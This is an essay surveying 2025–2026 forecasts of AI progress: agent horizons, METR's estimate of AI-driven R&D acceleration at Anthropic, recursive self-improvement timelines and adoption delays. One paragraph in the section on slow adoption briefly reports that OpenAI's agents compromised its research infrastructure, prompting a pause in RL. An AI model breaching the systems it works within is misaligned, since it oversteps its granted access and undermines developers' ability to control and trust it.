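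In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy predicted a "decade of agents." He thought it would take about ten years to build agents that a company could employ much as it employs a person, because agents at the time lacked several necessary abilities, including computer use and continual learning. He based this estimate on his experience of how long such problems take to solve, not on a fitted trend.

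Nobody can fully check Karpathy's ten-year forecast until 2035, but we can already test his list of missing abilities. Since his forecast, agents have become much better at using computers but have made less progress in learning lasting skills on the job, which is the harder part of what he predicted.

In December 2025, Patel expected general AI in "the next decade or two". He defined it as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. By 2030, he expected significant progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but not the automation of all knowledge work. He thought that models were becoming more useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted, even though they were becoming more impressive at the pace the optimists predicted.

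His June 2026 article, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes a nearer milestone. By the end of 2027, an agent might work alongside someone for a full week and then get a thumbs up or down from them. If they approve, the developer would distil what the agent learned into the model's weights, and experience from deployment would become the main source of improvement.

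By December 2026, agents seemed closer to doing a week of work than to learning from it. The best models could do about half of METR's checkable tasks that take people 27 hours, though agents working without help at OpenAI still failed more than half of much shorter tasks. Companies had begun to distil sessions into model weights, but only in batches and with stability problems on long tasks. Developers can also learn very little from a weekly rating about which of an agent's hundreds of decisions were good, so the rest of the training signal would have to come from the sessions.

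### OpenAI's two goals

According to eWeek, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI says it met the first goal on time, "according to our measurements". The company set the target, defined "intern" and decided that it had succeeded. Its definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. The result is therefore better evidence that OpenAI kept to its development plan than that an outside forecaster would have counted the goal as met.

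The 2028 system should advance deep learning and alignment research. People would still supervise the work, so this is less than the full automation that the AI Futures Project forecasts.

Whether the goal seems likely depends on which trend continues. OpenAI's internal success rates imply that the 50% horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, is about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every five months. It would reach about 23 hours, or three working days, by March 2028. On METR's tasks, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 700 hours, or four working months, by the same date. An agent with the shorter horizon would be a useful assistant, but one with the longer horizon would be much closer to what people mean by a researcher.

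### How much AI speeds up AI research

The biggest forecast revisions of 2026 followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where it examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true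 figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument.

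The finding also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

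Cotra explains that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling productivity, because models improve through more training compute as well as better methods. Suppose methods had supplied 60% of progress and compute 40%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must supply 1.6 units of progress instead of 0.6, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times.

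Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important:

speed of improving methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its old trend, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

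Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more experiment compute drove much of the acceleration. Under Cotra's formula, if experiment compute had grown to twice its expected level, AI would only need to multiply labour by 2 to 4.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback would be weaker and further acceleration would depend on the supply of chips. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation.

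### What feedback does to a forecast

METR's 3.6-month doubling time already includes the help that AI gives researchers today, so a forecaster who halved it because of the Anthropic report would count that help twice. The forecast date changes only if AI's help to researchers keeps growing.

METR's figures give a rough idea of how much. Suppose that AI's entire contribution appeared over the past year, while horizons rose tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by the end of that year, each doubling took about 15% less time than the one before, so q is 0.85. Continuing at the same rate of acceleration gives:

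| METR's estimate of the overall speed-up | Part due to AI | q | Time to a one-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further feedback | – | 1 | 22 months | Never |
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.94 | 19 months | 60 months |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 0.85 | 15 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.75 | 12 months | 14 months |

Feedback changes the date of a one-year horizon by less than a year. It matters far more to forecasts of superintelligence, which depend on the late part of the curve. The date of the infinite horizon varies by almost four years across the range METR considers believable.

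The calculation assumes that progress on Anthropic's index translates directly into horizons, and that no bottleneck appears as progress speeds up. But a training run still takes weeks, and each doubling may need more experiments than the last. The last column is best read as the date by which either the horizon has become infinite or something has slowed the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will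 be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their methods gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
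| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement supports the dates less than it appears to. If METR overestimated AI's contribution at Anthropic, for example, that one error would make several of the dates too early.

In their August model, a speed-up of this size by November also had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was probably wrong and looked for the error. They calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although measured capabilities had been behind it in July. A scenario can overestimate the pace of capabilities while underestimating AI's contribution to research, but such a large surprise within three months suggests that the forecast dates could easily move by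 a year or more again.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thinks AI research is similar enough to other checkable work that models will match the best researchers within a couple of years, and that they could then make rapid progress on everything else.

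In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that today's models are less productive because they lack abilities needed to learn well on the job, and that GPT-6 can't automate all white-collar work. But he now accepts an argument he had found very implausible a year earlier, that AI systems doing research could discover how to give AI a child's ability to learn, even if they lack that ability themselves.

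### Slow adoption and other delays

Even if models improve this fast, their effects on companies may come more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

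Suppose an agent that can run a company's accounts appears in 2028. The company still has to give it access, decide who is liable for its mistakes, satisfy auditors and reorganise jobs around it. If that takes five years, the effects arrive in 2033. If a breakthrough produced the agent a year earlier, that date might barely change, because the company would face the same delays.

Some evidence already supports this. AI has raised programmers' output far more than it has raised the number of software releases. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, which would leave much of a company's work to people even after it adopts AI.

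In his December 2025 essay, Patel called it "cope" to blame the slow spread of AI agents on the time companies take to adopt new technology. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to know in advance who will be good. An AI worker as capable as a person would be easier to hire, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and would come with a known record. He concluded that the agents of 2025 spread slowly because they weren't good enough.

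Patel is probably right about an agent that learns a job as a person does, at least for work that needs no licence and little trust. Kapoor and colleagues have the better argument about agents that don't learn this way, because a company has to rearrange its work around the agents' weaknesses. If such agents come first, adoption could be slow for several years and then speed up. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' internal results also suggests that adoption isn't the only obstacle, because agents fall well short of their benchmark horizons even at OpenAI and Google, which are eager to use them and know how.

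Developers may also slow down for safety. In July, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. When it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power for Astra-class RL experiments fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Brief restrictions on one model therefore may not delay research much, but an industry-wide pause could make every forecast in this section too early.

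### Facts and definitions

Some forecasts look incompatible only because they predict the dates of different events. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects it within a few years. She had defined full automation of AI research as the point at which firing a leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. An earlier milestone is the point at which AI can first make any progress without those staff.

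| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI research is fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | AI does research under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI research is almost fully automated | Around 2032 |
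| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents can work like employees | Around 2035 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

OpenAI could meet its March 2028 goal even if Kokotajlo is wrong, because its system would still need supervision. Karpathy's date could also be right even if AI automates most coding long before it can hold an ordinary job. Kapoor and colleagues mainly discuss effects on society, so they could be right about a slow transition even if a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect general AI early but its effects on the world late. She proposes asking how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make each year once AI does all the intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

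Tadepalli disagrees with the AI Futures Project on a factual question. He argues that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, and is no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else. Many sceptics expect the move from AI research to other fields to depend on data from those fields, which a researcher can't produce by thinking harder. If most of what makes a good manager or litigator can be learned only from results that are slow to arrive and can't be repeated, an automated laboratory would have to wait for those results or invent a much more efficient way to learn from them.

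Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how far AI can improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within the next three years, such improvement will produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates, while Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that self-improvement would continue for so long.

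Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 are far enough apart to test against each other. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
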